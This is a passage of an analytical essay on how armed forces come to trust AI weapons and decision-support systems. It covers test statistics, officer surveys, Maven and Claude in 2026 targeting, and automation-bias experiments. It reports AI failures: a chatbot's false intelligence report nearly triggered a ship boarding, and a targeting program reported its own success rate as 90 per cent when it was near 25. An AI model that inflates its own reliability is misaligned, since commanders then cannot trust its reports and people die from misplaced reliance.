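| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 3,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 3,050 |

A weapon exactly at the standard nearly always fails, and one ten times better passes about three times in four. Better performance does not shorten the test, but it does shorten the wait, because a better weapon spends less time going back for repairs. The wait can never fall below 3,000 trials. This fits the weak form of the trust-lag claim, in which the need for experience sets a minimum, and it counts against the strong form, in which better AI makes no difference. (A clean run after many attempts is also weaker evidence than one at the first attempt, so the table flatters the poorer weapons.)

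Test planners can also take a weapon's expected quality into account. Kensler (2014), in *Reliability Test Planning for Mean Time Between Failures*, a guide for American defence programmes, gives the example of an imaginary drone that must average at least 100 hours between failures. A popular rule of thumb, which aims for 80 per cent confidence, sets a test of 300 hours with one failure allowed. A drone that averages 200 hours, twice the requirement, passes only about 56 per cent of the time. It would have to average about 364 hours to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. Kensler recommends a test of about 908 hours with six failures allowed, which the 200-hour drone passes 83 per cent of the time. The programme can therefore spend its money on a longer test or on a much better drone. If the drone is excellent, the short test is a safe choice, but even a perfect drone would have to fly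 161 hours without a failure to give 80 per cent confidence.

All of this assumes that the standard stays fixed. A commander who wants proof that the new weapon fails no more than 1 time in 10,000, as its maker claims, needs 30,000 trials without a failure. Each tenfold improvement in the claimed failure rate requires ten times as many trials. Whether better AI lengthens or shortens the wait therefore depends partly on whether commanders require a weapon to meet a fixed standard or to match its maker's claim.

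The figure of 3,000 trials assumes that the tester has no other evidence. Zhao and colleagues show how to combine trials with earlier grounds for confidence, such as checks on a safety subsystem. If an assessor starts out 80 per cent sure that the failure rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000, their formula requires only about 1,730 clean trials to make the assessor 95 per cent sure that it is below 1 in 1,000, even on the most pessimistic assumptions about the other 20 per cent. (These percentages measure strength of belief.) The saving is useful, but the assessor needs grounds for the initial 80 per cent, and Zhao and colleagues accept that nobody can yet prove that a machine-learning design is correct.

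### Why war breaks the assumptions

The 3/p rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the system does not change between them, and that they resemble the situations in which crews will use the weapon. Frequent updates violate the second assumption, and war makes the other two much less likely to hold.

Trials are independent if the result of one gives no information about the result of the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calls the assumption of independence "only approximate, at best" for self-driving cars, because a car makes each decision in circumstances much like those of the last one. A battery under attack may fire at ten similar missiles in a few minutes, and whatever causes the software to make one error will probably cause it to make another. Suppose 3,000 engagements come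 in 300 raids of ten, and each raid goes entirely right or entirely wrong. The record then contains only 300 independent trials and supports a claim of about 1 failure in 100. Statisticians can allow for dependence between trials if they know about it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the chance that one failure follows another as a separate unknown.

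Representative conditions are harder to get because the enemy can change them. Rain does not adapt to a self-driving car's weaknesses, but an enemy who finds that a decoy fools the software will send more decoys, and the old failure rate will no longer apply. The American directive calls for weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries", but testers can only imitate the tricks they have thought of.

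Wartime records are often poor as well. Salako and Muhammad show that a log of failures that doesn't record their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. In air defence, the two types of failure are shooting at a friend and missing an enemy, and a commander needs a separate rate for each. Sometimes people cannot even agree on the total number of failures, as with the Scuds of 1991.

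These problems mostly mean that 3,000 trials are too few, which seems to support the view that trust can only grow with experience. But they also weaken combat experience as evidence. A well-designed test with friendly jets and broken transponders would have been closer to the conditions of 2003 than the 1991 war was.

### What the arithmetic says about people

The arithmetic limits how much trust a clean record can justify, but it does not describe how people come to trust a weapon. Even 47 interceptions out of 47 in 1991 would have ruled out only failure rates above about 6 per cent, yet the Army trusted Patriot without question. Another person might refuse to trust a weapon after 10,000 clean trials because of one story about a pilot's death. Showing that people's trust grows slowly, and that better performance cannot speed it up, would require studying people.

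The acceptable failure rate is also a judgement about what is at stake, which the arithmetic cannot settle. A commander facing an incoming missile with no other defence might reasonably accept a weapon that fails once in 20 times, and 59 trials without a failure are enough to show that a weapon does better than that. The same commander might want a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 before letting the weapon fire near an airliner's route. The choice of acceptable failure rate can change the required number of trials far more than most software improvements could.

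Some software gives advice that can't be checked against a right answer, such as which bridge to attack first, so its successes and failures can't be counted. Pfaff accepts that a reliability record can support trust in a program that identifies enemy vehicles, but finds it much less useful for one that proposes plans, because even a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff thinks commanders should check with each round of decisions whether the staff and the software together still make good sense of the situation, and that trust in such a system comes from this continuous use. This is a version of Hawley's rule for such software, but it offers no way to calculate how much use would be enough.

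## The case that evidence and training can build trust faster

Fighter pilots trust ejection seats they have never fired because engineers have tested the design, mechanics inspect each seat, and other pilots have survived using them. People who think armed forces can shorten the trust lag see AI weapons in much the same way. They regard trust as a judgement about reliability that any good evidence can inform, whoever gathered it. A commander's own combat experience with a weapon is only one source of that evidence, and often a small one.

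Pooling trial records across units can give commanders grounds to trust a system sooner, without any further testing. If 40 air-defence batteries each use the same software 75 times without a failure, a commander who counts only one battery's record can rule out failure rates above about 4 per cent. A commander who accepts all 40 records has 3,000 clean trials and can rule out rates above about 0.1 per cent. Relying on the other 39 batteries' records is reasonable if they ran the same version, met varied conditions and reported their failures honestly.

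### Borrowed trust

In a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill use the term "transitive trust" for trust in a person that carries over to a machine. Their best example, which involves no AI, comes from the French Army. When it introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in them. The army restored that confidence by making the machine's supervisor jump with a machine-packed parachute chosen at random. The paratroopers saw that the person who knew the machine best would risk death on its work, though they learned nothing about how it folded the canopy. Because the choice was random, the supervisor could not pick a good parachute.

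According to Balis and O'Neill, British users in 2022 had high confidence in their AI decision-support systems, partly because the algorithms were simple and partly because the few users had helped to develop them or knew the people who had. Balis and O'Neill expect the trust that comes from these personal ties to fade as more units get the software and fewer users know a developer. They suggest bringing developers closer to units, as French procurement does in some cases, and spreading positive stories from exercises and operations, because real operations are too rare to supply evidence quickly. Relying on such stories is risky because they can overstate how well a system works, as the U.S. Army's claim to have intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds did.

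Balis and O'Neill divide trust in a military AI system into five "trust points": the purpose for which people use it, the data it takes in, how it processes them, what it puts out, and the organisation around it. They treat these as multiplicative, so zero trust at one point means zero overall. For example, if a commander scored four of the points at 0.9 out of 1 but the data at only 0.2, suspecting that the enemy had tampered with them, overall trust would be about 0.13. Perfecting the other four would raise it to 0.20, while doubling trust in the data would raise it to 0.26. Nobody can really score trust this way, but the example shows how a much better algorithm could leave a commander nearly as reluctant as before, while an easier fix elsewhere could do more.

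The study also requires trust from political leaders and the public, which is a problem for the strong form of the trust-lag claim. A defence minister will never operate a Patriot console, and most voters will never see one, so any trust they have in a weapon rests on other people's judgement. Armed forces have always fielded weapons on that basis, so personal experience cannot be a requirement, at least for ministers and voters.

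### Kreps on the shrinking delay

Some of the historical adoption lag had little to do with combat experience. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, cites early laser-guided bombs in Vietnam and the US Navy's first attempts at networked battle management, which were technically workable well before the services used them widely. She blames long testing cycles, disputes between the services and slow changes to doctrine.

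She argues that AI has gone from research to combat in months. Sometimes senior officials push it through, as they did with Project Maven, an American programme to detect objects in surveillance video. Maven went from training its algorithms to live operations in under a year. Units also try out tools in exercises, or adopt commercial ones without asking permission. In Ukraine, units fought with Delta, a system that combines drone, satellite and sensor data for commanders, while developers refined it and delivered updates in days.

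This shows that institutions can remove delays once thought normal, but not that they earned anyone's trust faster. Kreps worries that training, doctrine and stress-testing have fallen behind, and her examples are at least as consistent with the rival view that forces rely on a system first and learn about it later. Delta comes closest to supporting the evidence view, because its users and developers could exchange information every few days. But they did so during a war, so a defender of the experience view could also cite it as support.

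Her remedies support the argument better than her history does. She wants the services to agree on how operators should respond to the software's stated confidence. Operators could act immediately when confidence is high, but would need human review when it is medium and would collect more information when it is low. Every recommendation would include a record of the model version and the supporting evidence. Commanders would also give several units identical inputs and compare their responses. With such records, the other 39 units could use one unit's experience as evidence.

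But the thresholds depend on the software's confidence being accurate. Balis and O'Neill cite a Defense One report on an Air Force targeting program that estimated its own success rate at 90 per cent when the real figure was closer to 25. A rule to fire on high confidence would have made that program more dangerous.

### Who decides what counts as trustworthy

Evidence can build trust only if people agree on what it should show. *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025) describes a contest inside the Pentagon over how to define trustworthy AI. Engineers would define it by technical assurance, such as resistance to tampering and formal laboratory tests. Lawyers and compliance officers would stress explainability and human approval. Plummer, a former Army officer and defence official, thinks their approach would mostly ensure that there is someone to blame.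 Operators would ask whether they could depend on the AI under pressure.

Plummer wants the operators' definition to take precedence, with the others supporting it. He would ask whether a system works when communications are poor, whether it reduces the mental load on its user, whether a command post can connect it to its other systems without an engineer, and whether it fails gracefully or catastrophically. He would have Congress require an assessment of operator trust before an AI system enters production, give units money to run their own field trials, and make the Pentagon's chief AI officer an arbiter between the competing definitions.

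He only partly supports the evidence view. He says that test reports cannot define trust, and that operators' trust is "earned in exercises, deployments, and dirty real-world fighting conditions." But he disagrees with the strong form of the trust-lag claim because he thinks policy can bring much of that experience forward. If operators try a weapon while engineers are still building it, part of the trust lag overlaps with development instead of following it.

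An operator trust gate would not have held back Patriot in 2002, because its crews trusted the system and would have approved it. Plummer's question about how a system fails would have been a better check, but crews can answer it only if someone has found the failures and shown them, which still requires engineers and testers. A useful gate would measure whether operators can tell the system's good recommendations from its bad ones and give little weight to how confident they feel.

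### Half a million daily users

The Pentagon is also, in effect, running a very large test of whether familiarity with AI builds trust. *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), a release from the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), announced a general-purpose AI service intended to cultivate an "AI-first" workforce. The service began with Google's Gemini and now also offers ChatGPT and Grok.

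Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*, reports figures that a senior official, James Mazol, gave on 22 September. About 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day. Two days after Mazol spoke, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more users in a single week than Mazol's total to date. One of the counts must have been out of date or measured something else, but either way more than half the workforce has tried GenAI.mil.

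Most use of GenAI.mil is office work, and DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) describes the platform's purpose as reducing drudgery. Still, Balis and O'Neill had recommended in 2022 that armed forces use AI in finance and human resources to spread familiarity beyond a few enthusiasts. That familiarity could plausibly carry over to combat tasks where the models are similar. An officer who has caught a chatbot citing a made-up regulation may check more carefully when a similar model supplies a list of targets. Mazol said the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

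An officer who has spent a year drafting memos with an AI has learned nothing about a radar classifier. Even within one model, skill at one task is a poor guide to skill at another. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, cites results published by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols therefore wants commanders to read results task by task, as they would a subordinate's qualifications. This implies that the officer's year of experience qualifies the AI only for drafting memos.

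The most direct evidence on carry-over is discouraging, though it comes from civilians. In *Adopting AI* (2023), Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about self-driving vehicles, robotic surgery, cyber defence and autonomous weapons. People who knew more about AI were more likely to support every use except weapons. People were also less supportive of automating tasks they were used to doing themselves, which suggests that experienced air-defence officers may be reluctant to automate their own work.

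Horowitz and colleagues had expected weapons to be an exception, because the public knows them from films and news stories and has not operated them. Soldiers have, so the exception may not apply to them. The surveys also predate ChatGPT, and they measured support for a policy rather than trust in a particular weapon. A later experiment by Kahn and colleagues found that trust was better calibrated among West Point cadets than among the public. They suggest that military education and exposure to AI help, but say they cannot prove it.

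Office use could even teach people to check AI output too little. A bad memo does little harm and its author can usually fix it, so people reasonably stop checking every line. Balis and O'Neill warn of "trust and forget" once a technology becomes familiar, and half a million people may be forming that habit through office use.

### When the testers are short of staff

Commanders who trust a system because others have tested it need those testers to be credible. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in May 2025 the US defence secretary cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The department's Responsible AI Office also lost staff just as it was developing clearer testing processes, and the department now relies on benchmarks that vendors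 supply.

The most recent public figures on the Maven Smart System, the targeting and command software that grew out of Project Maven, date from 2024. The system identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts in the same evaluations. It may be far better now, but outsiders have no way to check.

Some invented numbers illustrate the effect on a rational commander. Suppose the commander thinks a new weapon is as likely to be bad as good. A good weapon always passes the test, and a bad one passes 5 per cent of the time. After a pass, the commander should be about 95 per cent sure that the weapon is good. Now add a 30 per cent chance that overstretched testers merely copied the maker's figures, so that any weapon passes. The commander should then be only about 75 per cent sure. Making the real test so long that no bad weapon could pass it would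 raise this to just 77 per cent, so more testing by the same people barely helps once a commander doubts them.

Kane and Chaudhry conclude that proper funding for testing would speed adoption, because "a commander only fields what has passed a test they trust." This is too strong a description of how commanders behave. In the same article, they report that US Central Command used Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Its commanders may have seen better test results in private, or they may not have waited for any.

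### Accepting someone else's word

Even with an excellent test report, a commander still has to sign the order. Nichols argues that because an AI agent cannot be held accountable for its failures, its commander must own every authority and every risk. Unlike the French supervisor, who shared the paratroopers' danger, a weapons tester seldom shares the danger a commander faces.

A named official who vouches for the system would be a partial substitute, and Plummer wanted the chief of the Pentagon's AI office to be the arbiter of trust. But that office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, has become less open about who leads it. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office has removed all but two of its leaders from its website, and that spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven programme. Savan Kong,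 a former Pentagon official, told Vincent that openness about leadership builds trust and that removing the information "does the opposite".

Official approval can also protect people, as the self-defence rules protected the crew that shot down the Tornado. A commander who uses an approved weapon in an approved way may feel safe from blame, and so may rely on it without judging how reliable it is. That would shorten the adoption lag but would not improve calibration. Neither Nichols nor Plummer offers data on how commanders weigh a test report against their own exposure to blame, and this view depends heavily on how they do so.

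### What this view predicts

If trust is a judgement about reliability, then accurate figures on reliability should lead people to follow a good system more and a poor one less, even before they have used either. If the figures raise reliance on both, they increase confidence without calibrating it to each system's reliability.

A better weapon should also come into full use sooner, provided credible testers report the improvement. Crews who have trained on a system's known failures should catch its errors even if they have never been in combat. Explanations should help insofar as they tell users when the system is likely to be wrong, and exercises and flight tests should replace combat experience insofar as they resemble combat. Heavy users of GenAI.mil should be better than their colleagues at spotting bad advice from similar models, but no better at spotting errors from a missile-defence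 radar.

The view that evidence and training can build trust faster would be seriously weakened if commanders had a well-tested weapon, well-trained crews and an ally's clean record with the same software, but still restricted the weapon's use until they had their own combat experience with it.

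## The case that armed forces rely on systems before trusting them

US Central Command may not have waited for proof that Maven worked before using it to produce about 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Perhaps distrust seldom delays a useful system for long, because other pressures bring it into use before commanders trust it. A superior may order a unit to use it. Events may move too fast for people to work by hand, as they did in 1991, when Patriot crews facing Scuds turned to an automatic mode despite Army guidance to avoid it. Or commanders may fear losing to an enemy who doesn't hesitate to use such systems.

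If trust is a willingness to depend on a system, then a commander who doubts a system but uses it because everything else is worse still trusts it in a weak sense. A better claim is that people under pressure depend on systems with much less confidence in them than they would normally require.

Relying on a system before trusting it can be rational. Suppose 20 drones attack a base every night and its guns stop 12. A new AI-guided system arrives, and the commander thinks it is equally likely to stop 10 or 18. On average it would stop 14, so the commander should switch to it tonight. Waiting for better evidence would let two more drones through each night, on average. In peacetime, waiting would let no drones through, but a mistake by the system could still kill a friendly pilot, so the same commander with the same opinion of the system should leave it off.

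### Officers who support what they do not trust

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reported an experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the services draw their generals and admirals. Each officer read one of five descriptions of an AI technology, assigned at random. Four specified both the level of decision (battlefield or national strategy) and the type of oversight (human or machine). The fifth, the baseline, specified neither. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five.

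The officers' trust was 18.8 per cent lower than in the baseline group when machines oversaw strategic decisions, and 10.5 per cent lower when people did. When machines oversaw battlefield technology, the officers' support for it was significantly higher than their trust in it. Lushenko suggests that they "may feel obliged to embrace" a kind of warfare they dislike, because Army and Navy plans assume it.

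That fits the view that orders and plans can come before trust, but the evidence is weak. A support rating of four and a trust rating of three come from different questions, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. An officer might also support a technology to find out whether it deserves trust, and officers risk nothing by expressing support in a survey.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) fully describes a second experiment, run at the same colleges that month, which shows more about what the officers wanted. The experiment used a conjoint design, in which people rate invented products whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can separate the effect of each feature. Lushenko varied nine features: the platform, its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, the civilians it killed, the soldiers it saved, its contribution to the mission, the regulation it came under,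 and which other country had adopted it. Each officer rated nine combinations. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports nearly 100 responses, which gave more than 800 ratings.

The table gives the main effects on a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

| Change in the system | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
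| Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| The highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |

On the original five-point scale, full autonomy lowered trust by about a third of a point, and the highest civilian toll lowered it by about one and a quarter points. Fully autonomous systems still averaged 0.59, slightly on the trusting side of neutral, compared with 0.68 for shared control. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but officers on average trusted more precise systems more, even though they had only read descriptions of them.

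The officers trusted a system about equally whether China, Russia or an American ally had also adopted it, so fear of losing had no visible effect. In the first experiment, officers who worried about falling behind in an arms race did trust AI more, but Lushenko could not assign that worry at random. People who already think well of AI may be more likely to think it worth racing for. The view that pressure comes before trust concerns what frightened commanders do, which neither experiment measured. Lushenko accepts that a survey cannot reproduce the lost sleep and anxiety of a crisis.

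It is also unclear what sort of AI the officers had in mind. Lushenko presents the second experiment as evidence about strategic decisions, but its scenario had Army forces using "a new AI-enabled military technology" in a large war, and in his 2024 article he describes the results as being about the battlefield. The results are best read as general attitudes towards military AI. Lushenko also used a convenience sample, and younger people may differ. When he repeated the survey with nearly 500 officer cadets, they trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission.

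### Faster targeting in Iran

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the campaign against Iran. Steckler is a former Army aviation officer now at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. He cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, on how AI changed the pace of the work. Before computer vision (software that recognises objects in images), staff processed fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision raised that to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude to the Maven Smart System raised it to 5,000.

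Processing a target is not the same as striking it. The 13,000 strikes come to about 340 a day. If staff really had processed 5,000 targets every day, American forces would have struck about 7 per cent of them.

Steckler says software like Maven helps people process data for intelligence and targeting, while commanders keep the decision to use force. They still have to obey the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, and several levels of command normally approve a mission before it goes ahead. He does not say how long anyone spent on each target in Iran. If 100 officers each reviewed targets for 12 hours a day, they could give each target 12 hours of combined work at 100 targets a day, 72 minutes at 1,000, and about 14 minutes at 5,000. A person would approve every target in all three cases, but 14 minutes leaves much less time to discover that the software is wrong.

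The Pentagon had been developing Maven since 2017 and using parts of it in operations for most of that time, so a defender of the experience view could say that this was not rapid reliance on a new system, because commanders already had years of experience with much of it. Claude is the better test because it was a recent addition. If commanders needed years with each new component, they would have kept Claude out of a major campaign. Instead they used it in one, and the number of targets rose fivefold. But Steckler writes that Claude streamlined the operators' workflow, which may mean that it mostly moved information between steps, a task that requires less trust than choosing what to bomb.

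The use of AI also continued after a disaster on the first day of the campaign, when an American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, puts the death toll at more than 150, mostly children, while Steckler puts it at more than 175 children and teachers. Keating attributes the strike to data in the system that were probably outdated, though Maven's exact role is still in question. The known response was a software upgrade from Palantir, which makes Maven, meant to make the system re-check its underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. In 2003, by contrast, the Air Force took away Patriot batteries' permission to fire after Patriot killed allied airmen.

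The difference may be due to Patriot's errors killing people on its own side. Commanders may restrict a weapon sooner when it endangers their own forces than when it endangers foreign civilians. The war college officers gave the opposite impression, since civilian deaths lowered their trust more than any other factor Lushenko varied, but they were rating hypothetical weapons.

The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system, raises the same question about who bears the consequences of mistakes. According to the Israeli magazine +972, whose reporting Keating summarises, personnel early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choice of targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military rejected this account in 2024. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to check independently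 that each target was lawful. If +972 is right, this is the clearest recent case of a force relying heavily on software despite known errors, though personnel may have knowingly accepted the error rate rather than misjudged the software.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes another error from the war with Iran. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at a special operations command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated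 within the military.

Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed troops were getting ready to board it and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, found the chatbot's error and stopped the operation. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying.

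Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias, which is a fair description of the analyst but fits the commanders less well. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that the report looked like any other, and that officials discovered the use of AI only when they examined it. The commanders therefore relied on AI without knowing it. They trusted an analyst and a familiar format, so any doubts they had about chatbots could not have slowed them down.

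A commander cannot hold back a system whose output arrives under a colleague's name, which is a problem for the idea of a trust lag. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who passed on weak evidence without saying where it came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on.

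It is unclear whether the command changed its practice after the error, because neither it nor the Pentagon answered CNN's questions. The error happened in the spring, and in September CNN's sources said the military still had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. They also said that similar errors had happened before. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to investigate both the ship incident and Minab. Meanwhile, the push to adopt AI continued, and within two weeks of CNN's story the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee the use of drones and AI.

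The episode is good evidence that AI can influence important decisions before anyone has established when it is reliable, but it does little to show that people rely on AI they distrust. The analyst probably trusted the chatbot too much, and officials stopped the operation once they knew what the report was based on.

### What war can hurry

Steckler himself does not think pressure can replace trust. "Trust in AI systems will ultimately dictate the scale of their use," he writes, and he applies this to software as well as weapons. He also argues that total war against an equal opponent would reduce most barriers to adoption. He sorts these barriers into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight.

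He thinks political obstacles would ease first, as Congress stopped arguing over individual budget lines, and the bureaucracy would speed up too. Cultural resistance within the military would continue for a while. Even in Ukraine, senior leaders dismissed small first-person-view drones as low-tech until the alternative was losing more ground. Testing would get shorter, but money cannot quickly solve the hardest engineering problems or supply the batteries, rare earths and basic chips that American factories lack. Fitting new systems into a huge force would still be slow. In the near term, he also expects leaders to keep their authority to approve the use of force.

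The two halves of Steckler's position are consistent if war lowers the confidence that commanders require without raising the confidence they have. Ukraine has cut testing and approval for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. When Steckler asked a Ukrainian soldier about the risk of fielding technology that fails, the soldier replied, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This works because the drones are cheap and a failed one is usually a small loss. Steckler thinks that even in a total war commanders would still want some minimum of safety and reliability, and he expects this to push them towards cheap, less capable systems in large numbers. Wartime pressure may therefore lead forces to adopt systems sooner and to favour those that need the least trust.

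Haste can also cause heavy losses. During the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before it had finished testing the aircraft, and lost more B-29s to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

Steckler's own material includes a case in which combat did not make a commander adopt AI sooner. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in battle. Steckler blames missing doctrine and training. The story comes from one unnamed official, but it is what the experience view would predict. It is also what the example of the 20 drones would predict if the ship's existing defences were working well, because an untried system is a needless risk in combat unless the old one is failing.

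Orders can put a system into units without making crews rely on it. In 2014 the US Army began pairing its Apache attack helicopters with a reconnaissance drone called the Shadow, in a programme that ran until 2025. Steckler served in a squadron that the Army named its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to this pairing. Yet units began leaving their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat, and one company commander told him that they had more reliable and more lethal alternatives. The crews' low opinion of the drone was justified, because it took a long time to launch and could not fly in winds that an Apache could handle.

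Not every wartime delay is about trust. The United States agreed in May 2023 that Ukraine should have F-16 fighters, and the first arrived in August 2024. Ukraine could not fly them consistently until several months later, after crashes linked to pilot error. Ukraine was fighting for its survival and the F-16 had been in service for decades, so distrust of the aircraft can explain very little of the wait.

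### Software that recommends and weapons that fire

Most of the evidence for fast uptake concerns decision support, which requires little of its users. A headquarters can install it without buying new weapons, and a named officer answers for each decision. Users who only partly trust it can rely on it for easy cases and check the rest if they have time, but they can't do this with a weapon that fires by itself. The officers in Lushenko's study made the same distinction, with full autonomy lowering their trust further when the purpose was a strike. The speed of Maven's spread is therefore a poor guide to how soon commanders would let an autonomous weapon choose its own targets.

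But the slow arrival of such weapons is also not good evidence that commanders are slow to trust them. The adoption lag starts when a weapon is technically ready, and Steckler argues that small autonomous drones are not ready yet. The best object-recognition models that run on portable hardware perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 because people still outperform the available autonomous systems.

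The difference between systems that recommend targets and weapons that fire by themselves can also narrow. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. If an officer has a few seconds to approve a target and almost never refuses, the arrangement works much like supervisory control, whatever its official name. Experience with decision support would then be worrying evidence about weapons that fire by themselves.

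Some weapons already complete attacks without a person, and armed forces adopted them when the alternative was failure. Missile defence is the oldest example. In Ukraine, jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and some drones can now continue towards a target the pilot has chosen. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 per drone. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, although the strikes are still not very precise. A drone that has lost contact with its pilot is probably wasted anyway, so its unit needs little confidence in the software to use it. The unit would need far more confidence to use a weapon that picks its own targets in a town, where a pilot could have done the job.

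## Does better performance produce well-placed trust?

A drone unit whose pilot has already lost the signal risks little by relying on the software, but an air-defence crew looking at an unknown object needs to know whether to believe the software this time. Better performance might lead the crew to follow the system's advice more often, or it might help the crew tell good advice from bad. Only the second is calibrated trust, and experimenters have found it much harder to produce than the first.

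### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to sort military aircraft into friendly and hostile. Participants learned to look at the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then did ten real rounds, in which they had either ten or seven seconds to look at a partly obscured aircraft. After giving a first answer, they usually received advice, and could keep or change their answer.

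The experiment randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it, and whether the advice was right or wrong. This produced eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The claim of extensive testing raised that figure by less than two percentage points, after Horowitz and Kahn controlled for other differences between rounds and participants. Participants who scored below the median on a questionnaire about trust in AI responded to the tested and untested algorithms in much the same way, while those above it were substantially more likely to follow the tested one. If commanders respond similarly, a good test report will have the least effect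 on the sceptics who are holding a weapon back.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer on an algorithm's advice. They measured background with an index that combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience. The chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this reading, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, a little knowledge makes them overconfident, and a lot makes them selective about when to rely on it.

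The top of that curve probably describes very few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer is also not necessarily over-reliance, since it can correct a mistake. Among people who had done badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn looked at the changes that either corrected or introduced a mistake. The share that corrected one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. So knowledge may have helped the weaker participants pick the right advice, as well as changing how much of it they took.

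The adviser's real performance never varied, though. Right and wrong advice came up equally often, so the extensively tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one, and neither beat a coin toss. The experiment shows what a reputation for good performance does to people, which is a different matter from good performance itself. (A commander reading a test report is in much the same position.)

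### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, which trains many US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted mistakes only in the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

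| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice (share of all easier AI rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice (share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for background) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct advice (share of all easier AI rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
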